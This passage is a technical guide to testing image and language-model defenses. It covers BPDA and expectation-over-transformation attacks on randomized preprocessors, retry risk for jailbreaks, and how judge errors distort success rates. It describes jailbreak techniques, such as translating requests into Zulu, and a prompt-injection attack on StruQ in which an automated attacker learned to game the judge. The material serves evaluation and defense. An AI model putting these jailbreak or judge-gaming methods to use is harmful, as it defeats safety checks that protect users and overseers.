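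Sabre's code changed repeatedly after Carlini broke it. The third version rounded values to eight levels inside a denoising network. This gave PGD a gradient of zero, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 appeared to be 90%. When Carlini removed the rounding during the attack and restored it for scoring, accuracy fell to 0%. Omitting the rounding from both the forward and backward passes of the attack was enough to break Sabre, although the same approach was not enough against PixelDefend.

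### Masking that the signs miss

Athalye and colleagues caution that their list may not cover every case, so researchers have added other checks. *DRIFT*, a 2025 paper proposing a stochastic defense, checks for gradient masking by nudging each image slightly in ten random directions and comparing the actual change in loss with the change the gradient predicts. The two changes agreed closely, and the gradients were neither tiny nor huge, which the paper takes as evidence against masking.

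This check catches incorrect gradients, but a correct gradient can still point an attack in the wrong direction. Sabre's second version used a rounding function that sloped slightly downward between its upward jumps. With a small enough nudge, the check would have confirmed that slope, even though following it took PGD away from successful attack images.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used two stronger checks in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defense combines predictions from randomly altered copies of an image at several resolutions. Its inventors had shown that an attack aimed at the label "cat", with no limit on how much it could change the image, produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were sound. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of nearby images and found a surface full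 of spikes.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, which retrains the model's last layer to guarantee that every image has a successful attack image nearby. The attack used by the defense's inventors found one for only 60% of images, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness. Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the attack by replacing the rule for combining predictions with a plain average, averaging over the randomness, and taking more steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% to 11%.

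### When the substitute is poor

A successful BPDA attack refutes the claim because the tester scores the final image on the real defense, but a failed attack may only mean that the substitute gave bad gradient directions. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, compared substitutes on BaRT, which applies many image transformations in random order. An attack that used trained networks as substitutes for most of the transformations, as BaRT's inventors had done, left the defense with 52% accuracy. Using the identity function as the substitute reduced accuracy to 36%, and using exact gradients wherever they existed, with trained substitutes for the rest, reduced it to 25%.

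The trained networks thus did worse than no network. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel depended only on input pixels at most ten places away, so the networks couldn't imitate a crop that moves pixels much farther. They were also trained on unmodified images, but during the attack they received images already changed by earlier transformations. And when several substitutes are chained, a single bad one can ruin the whole gradient.

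The best way to get gradients depends on the preprocessor. For JPEG at 4/255, Räber and colleagues got accuracy down to 5.19% with a trained network, 8.72% with a smoothed version of JPEG and 18.70% with the identity. For CRDR, a compressor that fills in realistic detail, the identity only lowered accuracy from 61.72% to 56.36%, which would make the defense look nearly immune. Exact gradients lowered it to 35.88% after ten steps and about 19% after 400. The 19% looks more like real robustness than Hyperprior's result did, because accuracy hardly changed between 200 and 400 steps and fell to 1.30% when the budget rose to 16/255.

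The same mistake explains Sabre's original result. Its preprocessor was differentiable, but the test code replaced it with the identity when computing gradients. When Carlini removed the substitute, accuracy fell to 0%. Testers of diffusion purifiers often choose the identity to save time and memory, as *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes.

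*Localize and Neutralize* (2026) defends vision-language models against instructions hidden in images by masking the $k$ parts of the encoded image that it ranks as most suspicious. This selection has no useful derivative. An attack that replaced it with a smooth selection failed, although other adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate. The smooth attack may have failed because the defense resists it or because the smooth selection behaves too differently from the real one, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which.

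A tester should therefore use exact gradients wherever they exist and try more than one substitute for everything else. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by whichever attack did best on it, which gives a lower accuracy than using only the attack with the best average. Running each substitute once with no limit on the perturbation size also helps. If the model still labels some images correctly, the attack needs more work, and its result at 8/255 is not yet evidence for the defense.

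## Averaging over random preprocessing

BPDA gives an attacker a usable gradient for one run of a preprocessor. A stochastic defense draws new random values on each run, so the gradient changes too. A PGD step that raises the loss under one draw may lower it under another. Since the attacker can't know which values the defender will draw, they must find one image that fools the model under most draws from the distribution $T$.

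### Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the standard tool for averaging over random preprocessing. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to build physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. Athalye and colleagues then used it against defenses, replacing the changes in viewpoint with the defender's random preprocessing.

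The attacker replaces the loss for a single draw with the average loss over all draws:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),\,y)\big]$$

If $T$ has a finite number of members, $J$ is a weighted sum of losses, one for each possible transformation. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The weights are constants, because the defense draws $t$ without looking at the image. The gradient of the expectation is therefore the expectation of the gradients:

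$$\nabla J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),\,y)\big]$$

For continuous randomness, such as Gaussian noise, an integral replaces the sum, and the same equation holds under mild conditions. The attacker can now estimate the right-hand side by drawing $m$ transformations from $T$ and averaging their gradients:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(f(t_j(x)),\,y)$$

The attacker takes one PGD step in the direction of the sign of $\hat g$, discards the $m$ draws, and makes new ones for the next step. The estimate is correct on average for any $m$, even 1, and a larger $m$ only reduces its variance. If the preprocessor has no useful derivative, the attacker computes each of the $m$ gradients with BPDA.

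### How many draws it takes to get a sign right

PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so scatter matters when it is large enough to flip the sign. Suppose one pixel's gradient from a single draw is normally distributed with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, so the correct sign is positive. The average of $m$ draws has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the attacker gets the sign right with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{m})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

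| Draws per step | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the correct sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 98% |

An attacker who uses only one draw per step can still average over steps. Over 400 steps, about 54% move the pixel the right way and 46% move it back, so on average it ends up 32 steps in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 20. This takes 400 gradients, the same as one step with 400 draws.

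The steps have to be small for this to work. With a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, four net steps take the pixel to the edge of its range, so its final position depends mostly on the last few draws. With a step size of 0.2/255, 32 net steps add up to 6.4/255, which is still within the budget. (The calculation assumes that the average gradient stays the same as the image changes, which is only roughly true.)

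### Random resizing and padding

Cihang Xie and colleagues recognized in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 combinations of size and position. They called this "computationally impossible" and thought such an attack might not converge. Instead, they tested attacks on a fixed set of 21 patterns: four image sizes at five positions each, plus the full-size image.

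One of these attacks was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which iteratively searches for the smallest change that fools a model. It left the Inception-v3 classifier with 0.6% accuracy on the 21 patterns and 62.9% on freshly drawn ones. The attack had overfitted to those 21 patterns, so its images often failed on others. The strongest attack in the test took a single gradient step of 10/255 and left 32.8% accuracy. A one-step attack that beats an iterative one is usually a sign of gradient masking, but this comparison isn't quite fair because the Carlini-Wagner attack keeps its changes small while the one-step attack uses its whole budget.

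Athalye and colleagues applied EOT with a smaller budget of 8/255, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. They also made the model output their chosen wrong label every time, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten runs.

EOT avoids the obstacle Xie and colleagues had in mind because the attacker doesn't have to try every pattern. The attack used 1,000 steps with 30 sampled patterns each, or 30,000 gradients per image. Using every pattern at every step would have taken about 12.5 million gradients. Each step also sampled new patterns, so the attack could not overfit to a fixed set.

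### Whether the breaks needed EOT

After results like this, many researchers assumed that ordinary PGD fails against stochastic defenses and that attackers need EOT. Gao and colleagues tested this assumption on five defenses that others had broken with EOT. They reran the original attack code with $m = 1$, otherwise changing only settings such as the number of steps $k$ and the step size.

| Defense | Original attack, $k \times m$ | Success | Attack with one draw, $k$ | Success |
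|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous network functions | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detector that adds noise to the input | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

An attack that used at most 200 of the 12,528 random resizing and padding patterns broke that defense completely. For random cropping, Gao and colleagues kept the number of attack steps the same and cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.001. They attribute the results to the averaging that a long attack does across its steps.

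Only the top two defenses in the table are random preprocessors. The one with discontinuous functions isn't random. Its attackers averaged gradients over random points near the image to smooth out the jumps. The table lists 1,000 draws for this attack, but Gao and colleagues say the number rose from 100 to 20,000 as the attack ran. The table is therefore good evidence that one-draw attacks can be strong, but it includes few random preprocessors.

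Gao and colleagues also tested a simple preprocessor that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. They attacked 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with a budget of 8/255 and 50 gradients per image:

| Attack | Steps $k$ | Draws $m$ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 10 | 5 | 100% |
| Untargeted | 50 | 1 | 100% |
| Targeted | 10 | 5 | 99.0% |
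| Targeted | 50 | 1 | 99.0% |

A rotation of up to 90 degrees changes an image far more than a shift of a few pixels, yet 50 gradients were enough with either split. Someone who proposes a randomized defense therefore can't dismiss a successful EOT attack as something only a sophisticated attacker could manage. Gao and colleagues advise testers to tune the standard attack before trying more elaborate ones, because tuning it shows how little an attacker needs.

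### When averaging within a step helps

EOT did help when the noise was strong. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every pixel and took a majority vote over 500 noisy copies. With a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, ordinary PGD did well if it ran for enough steps. At 0.5, a targeted attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. Both attacks used 1,000 gradients per image and the best step size the team found for them.

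Noise of 0.5 is about sixteen times the attacker's budget of 8/255, so the gradients probably vary a lot from draw to draw. Gao and colleagues add that targeted attacks are more likely to benefit from EOT, because pushing an image toward a specific label requires more precise gradients than pushing it toward any wrong label.

The step size has to change with the number of draws. Gao and colleagues found that one-draw attacks did better with small steps and EOT with larger ones. Comparing the two at a single step size may show only which attack that step size suits.

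More randomness can also slow an attack without stopping it. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, attacked a defense of their own that shifts every pixel value by a random amount and then rounds it to a few levels. Using BPDA and EOT together, they needed about 45 iterations to give the chosen wrong label an average probability of 0.6 when the shifts went up to 0.1, and about 140 when they went up to 0.2. The attack also needed larger changes to the image, which matters if the claim sets a tight perturbation budget. Sharad and colleagues conclude that such randomness can't stop a white-box attacker but may be good enough against one with little time.

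### Why $k \times m$ measures the cost

Gao and colleagues measure an attack's computation by $k \times m$, the number of gradients it computes per image. When one batch of images fills the graphics card's memory, each extra draw takes as much time as an extra step. If there is spare memory, the attacker can compute the $m$ draws in parallel, so the running time depends mainly on $k$.

Optimization theory gives a rough idea of how to divide the product. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a result for smooth, convex problems (those with no false optima). After $k$ steps with noisy gradients of standard deviation $\sigma$, the remaining error is on the order of $1/k + \sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Averaging $m$ draws divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{m}$, which gives

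$$\text{error} \;\sim\; \frac{1}{k} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k\,m}}.$$

For a fixed $k \times m$, the second term doesn't depend on the split, and the first term is smallest when each step uses only one gradient. This fits the results of the rotation test and most of the five defenses, but not the test with noise of 0.5. The formula is only a guide, because a neural network's loss is not convex, and PGD keeps only the signs of the gradients and pulls pixels back when they exceed the budget. A tester therefore has to find the best split by experiment.

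### BaRT and its break

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) proposes combining many weak transformations into one strong defense, called BaRT. It has a pool of 25 transformations, including blurring, noise, color changes and coarser rounding of colors. For each image, BaRT picks up to ten at random and applies them in random order.

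The team knew about the earlier breaks and included both BPDA and EOT in its tests. Its own account for a general audience, NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, reports that the team could defeat each transformation when it was used alone. Against ten at once, targeted attacks never succeeded, and the defended classifier kept 36% accuracy under attack. An adversarially trained classifier kept 1.5%, and from these two figures the team claimed a 24-fold improvement. The defense lowered accuracy on clean images from 76% to 65%. The team used up to 40 EOT iterations, which it called unheard of, and all the attacks together took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX machines.

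The 24-fold figure is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any accuracy is a large multiple of 1.5%. The two classifiers also had different architectures.

Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT because its inventors couldn't share the code or the trained model. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and 40 attack steps. Replacing the inventors' trained networks with exact gradients wherever these existed reduced accuracy to 25%. They then removed the transformations that have no derivative, so they could compare approximate gradients with exact ones. On this version, the attack with exact gradients left 26% accuracy, compared with 41% when the identity function approximated the transformations and 65% when the trained networks did. All of these attacks used EOT, but averaging over more draws reduces only random error. It doesn't correct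 an error that every draw's gradient shares.

Next, Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defense of this type they could. It used 33 transformations, all differentiable or with smooth replacements, and an automated search tuned their settings for robustness. This defense labeled 89% of clean images correctly. Standard EOT reduced that to 71%, which would have looked like a major success for the defense. Their own attack reduced it to 6%, with four changes:

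- **Order of transformations.** Standard EOT drew a new order for each of the ten draws in a step. Keeping one order for all ten, and changing it at the next step, reduced accuracy from 71% to 51% by itself. This biases each gradient toward one order, but the draws agree more often.
- **Loss.** Standard EOT computes the loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new attack averages the model's raw scores over the draws and then maximizes the gap between the best wrong label and the correct one.
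- **Path of the gradient.** The classifier has shortcut connections that skip over some of its layers. The new attack gives more weight to the gradient that passes through these shortcuts, which varies less from draw to draw.
- **Momentum.** The attack moves along running averages of past gradients instead of the latest one alone, which is another way to average over draws. Without momentum, but with the new loss and gradient path, accuracy fell only to 51%.

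The 6% applies to this tuned defense, not to BaRT itself. On the small images of CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the same attack left 30% accuracy, so the defense kept some robustness. But an adversarially trained classifier with no randomness kept 45% on CIFAR-10 and 37% on Imagenette. Under the stronger attack, this kind of defense did worse than adversarial training, whereas BaRT's inventors had claimed that BaRT did better.

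AutoAttack, a package of four attacks often used as a standard benchmark, did even worse than EOT. The classifier kept 85% accuracy on Imagenette when AutoAttack used ten draws per step, and 89% when it used its special mode for random defenses, which takes 20 draws. The second figure is about the same as with no attack. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that AutoAttack usually stops working on an image after the first wrong label, which is sensible for a fixed classifier, but a random one may label the same image correctly on the next run.

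### Choosing the number of steps and draws

Testers often increase an attack's steps and draws until its success rate levels off. That is necessary, but the tests by Sitawarin and colleagues show how misleading the plateau can be. The table gives the accuracy left on Imagenette with ten draws per step:

| Attack | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 82% | 73% | 72% |
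| New loss and fixed order | 81% | 66% | 58% |

Increasing standard EOT from 200 to 800 steps barely strengthened the attack. More draws didn't help either, as accuracy at 200 steps was 75% with five draws and 76% with 20. A tester who followed the usual rule would have stopped there and reported accuracy of about 72%. The plateau was a limit of the attack, since a better attack reduced the same defense's accuracy to 6%. Even the better attack needed more than 1,000 steps to level off.

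The following procedure takes this into account:

1. Pick about 200 images and a starting cost, such as 1,000 gradients per image.
2. Divide the cost in several ways, from 1,000 steps of one draw to 50 steps of 20. Try several step sizes for each split, including very small ones for single draws. Gao and colleagues used 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255.
3. Score every attack image on new random draws. If it works much better on the draws used to make it, the attack has overfitted, as the one with 21 fixed patterns did.
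4. Take the best split and double both $k$ and $m$, which multiplies the cost by four. Adjust the step size again. Repeat until the success rate stops rising, then try raising $k$ alone and $m$ alone.
5. At the plateau, change the loss, add momentum, and hold part of the randomness fixed within each step. If the success rate rises, go back to step 2 with the improved attack.
6. Run the final attack on images that played no part in the tuning, and publish $k$, $m$, the step size and the results at each cost.

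With invented numbers, steps 2 to 4 might produce these results:

| Steps $k$ | Draws $m$ | Gradients per image | Best step size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5/255 | 61% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1/255 | 68% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2/255 | 70% |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 4/255 | 59% |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 2/255 | 82% |
| 400 | 40 | 16,000 | 1/255 | 88% |
| 800 | 80 | 64,000 | 1/255 | 89% |

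With 200 images, a success rate near 70% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the difference between 68% and 70% is within sampling error. The rise from 70% to 82% is probably real, but the last quadrupling barely raised the success rate.

How much testing is needed depends on the claim. If the defender claimed that attacks succeed at most 30% of the time, the attack in this table that needs the least compute already refutes it, and the tester can stop after confirming the result on new images. If the success rate had leveled off at 20%, the tester would have to do step 5 thoroughly before treating that as evidence for the defense.

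## Counting successes when answers vary between tries

The same attack image may fool a randomized defense on one run and not on the next, and a language model may refuse a request nine times and answer it on the tenth. The tester therefore has to decide how many times to run the defense on each input, and how many of those times it must fail for the attack to count as a success.

Many papers run the defense once on each final attack input. This gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate per run, but it can't show how the failures are spread across inputs. Suppose every attack image has a 10% chance of fooling defense A on each run, while 10% of the images always fool defense B and the rest never do. With one run per image, both defenses have about 90% robust accuracy. With ten runs per image, A gets only about 35% of the images right every time, while B still gets 90%. Purifiers can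 behave like A. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that 46% of its attack images beat DiffPure on some runs but not on others.

### The retry argument

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, describe an attacker who submits the same input again and again until the classifier makes a mistake. They call the advantage this gives the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking for something until a parent gives in. The attacker needs no gradients and only has to see the label. If the classifier is right with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, then

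$$P(\text{right on all } N \text{ tries}) = p^N.$$

If a randomized classifier has a 95% chance of being right on each independent try, it has a 60% chance of being right on all of ten tries and an 8% chance of being right on all of 50. Repeating the same input doesn't help an attacker against a deterministic classifier, because it gives the same answer every time.

If a jailbreak works with probability $q$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is $1-(1-q)^N$. At $q = 2\%$, that is 18% after ten tries, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100.

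These figures assume that the tries are independent. That is reasonable if the service draws new random numbers for every query and the attacker starts a new conversation each time. The assumption fails if the service returns a stored answer or computes its "random" numbers from the input.

The formula also applies only to a single request with a fixed $q$, but $q$ differs between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats $q$ as unknown and gives it a beta distribution, from a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Suppose the average success rate per try is 2%. If every request has exactly that rate, 87% of them succeed within 100 tries. If the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49, the share that succeeds within $N$ tries is $N/(N+49)$, or 67% for 100 tries. If 2% of the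 requests always work and the others never do, the share stays at 2%. Trying each request once can't distinguish these cases, so the tester has to run each request repeatedly.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in Llama 2 chat models in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts at various temperatures (the temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words). About 20% of single responses counted as harmful, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one harmful response among the 49 rose with temperature, because many prompts went from almost no chance of producing a harmful response to a small chance.

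### Worst-of-N scoring

Worst-of-N scoring measures the retry risk directly. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if run $i$ on input $j$ goes wrong, and 0 if it doesn't. For $S$ inputs with $N$ runs each,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\;\max_{1\le i\le N} A_{ij}.$$

The maximum is 1 if any of the $N$ runs goes wrong. For a classifier, subtracting the result from 1 gives the worst-of-N robust accuracy.

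This is the right score for an attacker who needs only one success and can retry easily and without penalty, such as someone running a downloaded model at home. It is too harsh when the service blocks accounts after a few failures. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) notes that ten tries may suit a login system that then locks the attacker out, while spammers can retry as often as they like. For an attacker who gets only one chance, such as with a prompt injection in an email that an AI agent will read once, the average failure rate per run is a better measure of the risk.

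Because the right $N$ depends on the service, a tester should publish the success rate at several values. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend a curve of success against the number of requests. One set of runs is enough to draw it. If $c$ of $n$ runs on an input went wrong, the chance that $k$ of those runs, picked at random, include at least one of the failures is

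$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For an input with two failures in 20 runs, this gives 10% for one try and 76% for ten. Averaging these values over all inputs gives one point on the curve for each $k$.

Success rates for different numbers of tries measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a paper that reported 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for GCG, the token-substitution attack. The 89% came from the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

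Retries also raise the success rate of inputs that nobody has attacked. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 unmodified requests from a large comparison of jailbreak methods, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that comparison had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Retries have a similar effect on images. In the *DiffHammer* tests, DiffPure's accuracy on clean images fell from 91% to 77% under worst-of-10 scoring. A tester should therefore give the unmodified inputs the same number of runs and report both results, because the difference between them is what the attack itself added.

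### Requiring every run to fail

Athalye and colleagues used the opposite rule against random resizing and padding, counting an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten runs. They also applied this rule to stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network. At a budget of 8/255, their attack reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0% by the ordinary count and to less than 10% by the stricter one.

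The ten-out-of-ten rule favors the defender, so an attack that passes it is very convincing. But the rule is a poor way to show that a defense works. An attack that fools the classifier on 90% of runs passes only 35% of the time, so the defender could report 65% robust accuracy for a system that is wrong on 90% of runs under attack.

The table compares the rules for a single input, assuming independent runs:

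| Failure rate per run | Any of 10 runs fails | All 10 runs fail | Majority vote of 11 copies fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 30% | 97% | Almost 0% | 8% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 0.6% | 75% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 35% | Over 99.9% |

### What a majority vote does

The first two rules in the table are ways of scoring a test, while a majority vote over randomly altered copies, like SmoothLLM's, changes the defense itself. If each of 11 copies fails independently with probability $q$, and all the failures give the same wrong answer, the vote fails when at least six copies do:

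$$P(\text{vote fails}) = \sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}q^k(1-q)^{11-k}$$

At $q$ = 30%, the vote fails 8% of the time. At 60%, it fails 75% of the time, so the vote has made the defense worse. Voting amplifies whichever side leads, and more copies amplify it further. With 101 copies, the two failure rates become about 0.001% and 98%. (If the wrong copies disagree among themselves, the right label can win with fewer than half the votes, which helps the defender.)

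An attack that fools 30% of copies is a poor test of a voting defense. The attacker has to keep optimizing until the attack fools more than half the copies, and the tester has to score the final input by the result of the vote.

Voting reduces the risk from repeated tries but doesn't remove it. If the defender draws 11 new copies for each query, an attacker who beats the vote 8% of the time will beat it at least once in ten tries with probability 56%. Lucas and colleagues found that even a vote over 100 noisy copies lost accuracy under repeated tries and became less accurate than a version that reused the same noise.

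### When the judge is wrong

When the defended model answers in text, the choice of judge can change the measured success rate more than the choice of attack.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, with 50 requests per model, and scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second judge was a trained classifier. The third was a language model following the instructions of StrongREJECT, a scoring method that asks whether the response is a refusal ($r$ = 1 if it is, 0 if not) and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5:

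$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A response counted as a success if $z$ was above 0.5. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the StrongREJECT criteria. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English.

No judge was always the strictest. An attack that wraps the request in science fiction had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the StrongREJECT criteria.

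Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the 50 original requests, with no jailbreak, 100 times each. With a single try per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 tries, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier, 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria, and about 42% by an informal reading by hand. Some of the other "successes" were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

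*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods with human labels. Agreement with the human labels varied widely even when the same language model did the judging, so the instructions given to the model matter too. The best methods split the decision into smaller questions, as StrongREJECT does.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of these errors in a formula. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate for single responses, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the tester will measure

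$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In one example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. But it detects 76% of the successes on the first system and 90% on the second, and its false positive rates are 16% and 30%. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, which makes the second system look less safe than the first.

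A preprocessing defense can cause this problem if it changes how the model writes. A model that sees a blurred image or a garbled prompt may give vague or confused answers, which the judge may misread more often than the undefended model's clear answers. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) compared two popular judges on 5.27 million responses. The attack success rates measured with the two judges differed by as much as 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models.

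A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate more when the attacker has many tries. Suppose a defense never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If these errors are independent, worst-of-100 scoring will give a success rate of about 63%. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend reading the flagged responses, especially when an attack makes many tries.

An automated attack can also learn to exploit the judge, because it is rewarded for any input that raises the score. Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, by trying to make the model output a particular phrase. Their attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This raised the score but revealed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. In their competition for human attackers,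 people decided disputed cases where the automatic check had failed.

One precaution is to score the final responses with a different judge from the one that guided the attack. *MT-JailBench* (2026) counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed, and measured success rates fell most for attacks previously scored by more permissive judges. But judges can share a weakness, so people still have to read some responses. For *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses that work on the input, three people checked a subset of the judge's labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples for each new attack or defense.

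The sample should include responses that the judge called safe, since otherwise the tester can't estimate how many successes it missed. With both error rates, the tester can solve the formula for $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

If the judge labels 30% of responses as successes, and it correctly labels 90% of real successes but wrongly labels 10% of failures as successes, the true success rate is about 25%. The tester needs separate estimates of the judge's error rates for the defended and undefended systems.

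### Other sources of noise

Beyer and colleagues looked at the whole process of testing language models and found problems well before the judging stage. Small technical choices can change the result as much as a defense might. They ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several setups that a careful researcher might choose, varying the template that formats the conversation, the filter for forbidden tokens and the numerical precision of the model. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and was 47% without one. In a test on Llama 2, mishandling an invisible whitespace token lowered the success rate by 28%.

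A drop from 85% to 71% could therefore come from the defense or from an accidental change in the setup. To tell which, the tester has to run the defended and undefended models with the same code, template and settings.

Most tests also have the model choose the most likely token at every step, which makes its answers repeatable, but real services usually sample instead. Beyer and colleagues argue that this makes models look safer than they are, because the tests miss harmful answers that appear in only a small share of samples. They recommend sampling several responses at realistic settings and judging each one.

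### How much a small sample can show

Common sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, but Beyer and colleagues found papers that used only 40 or 50. With 75 successes in 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two defenses that score 45% and 55% on a test of this size may be equally good.

Small samples are especially weak evidence that attacks never succeed. If the true success rate is $u$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent requests is $(1-u)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

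$$u = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Requests with no success | True rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

(These are one-sided limits. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at 3.6% for 100 requests.)

If every request had a 3% success rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once 95% of the time. A defender who saw no successes in 100 single tries therefore can't claim much about persistent attackers.

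For a claim about the share of requests that succeed, $n$ is the number of requests, however many times each one is run. Ten requests with 100 runs each give 1,000 responses, but they cover only ten requests, and another request may be much easier to jailbreak.

These limits account only for random variation in the sample, for one particular attack. A better attack could have a much higher success rate on the same requests.

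Showing that an attack works takes far less data. Beyer and colleagues accept that 50 requests can be enough when the effect is large. If a defender claims that attacks succeed at most 5% of the time and an attacker succeeds on 40 of 50 requests, that sample is enough to reject the claim.

### The cost to ordinary users

Testers should report each attack result alongside how much the defense worsens results for ordinary users, measured with the same settings. If a tester measures security with strong noise and accuracy with weak noise, the two results describe different defenses.

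The main drawback of a randomized or purifying defense for an image classifier is lower accuracy on clean images. Average accuracy over single runs is the right measure of this loss, since most users submit a picture once.

For a language model, the tester should also count false refusals. Beyer and colleagues found that many papers on defenses report general ability but not how often the model refuses harmless requests. They recommend questions that sound dangerous but are clearly harmless, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop. These tests need only one response per question, so a large sample is practical. False refusals matter for filters, for example, because Nasr and colleagues found that many of their successful prompt injections looked so ordinary that a filter couldn't have caught them without flagging many more harmless inputs.

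The third drawback is delay, because a vote over 11 copies needs 11 runs of the preprocessor and the model. The defender can save time by running them in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

With invented numbers, a complete result for an image purifier in front of a vision-language model might look like this:

| | No defense | One purified copy | Vote of 11 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
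| Harmful requests answered, one try | 82% | 12% | 5% |
| Harmful requests answered within 10 tries | 96% | 41% | 18% |
| Same, with an ordinary photo instead of the attack image | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Ordinary image questions answered correctly | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 6% | 5% |
| Median time to answer | 1.0 s | 1.8 s | 4.5 s |

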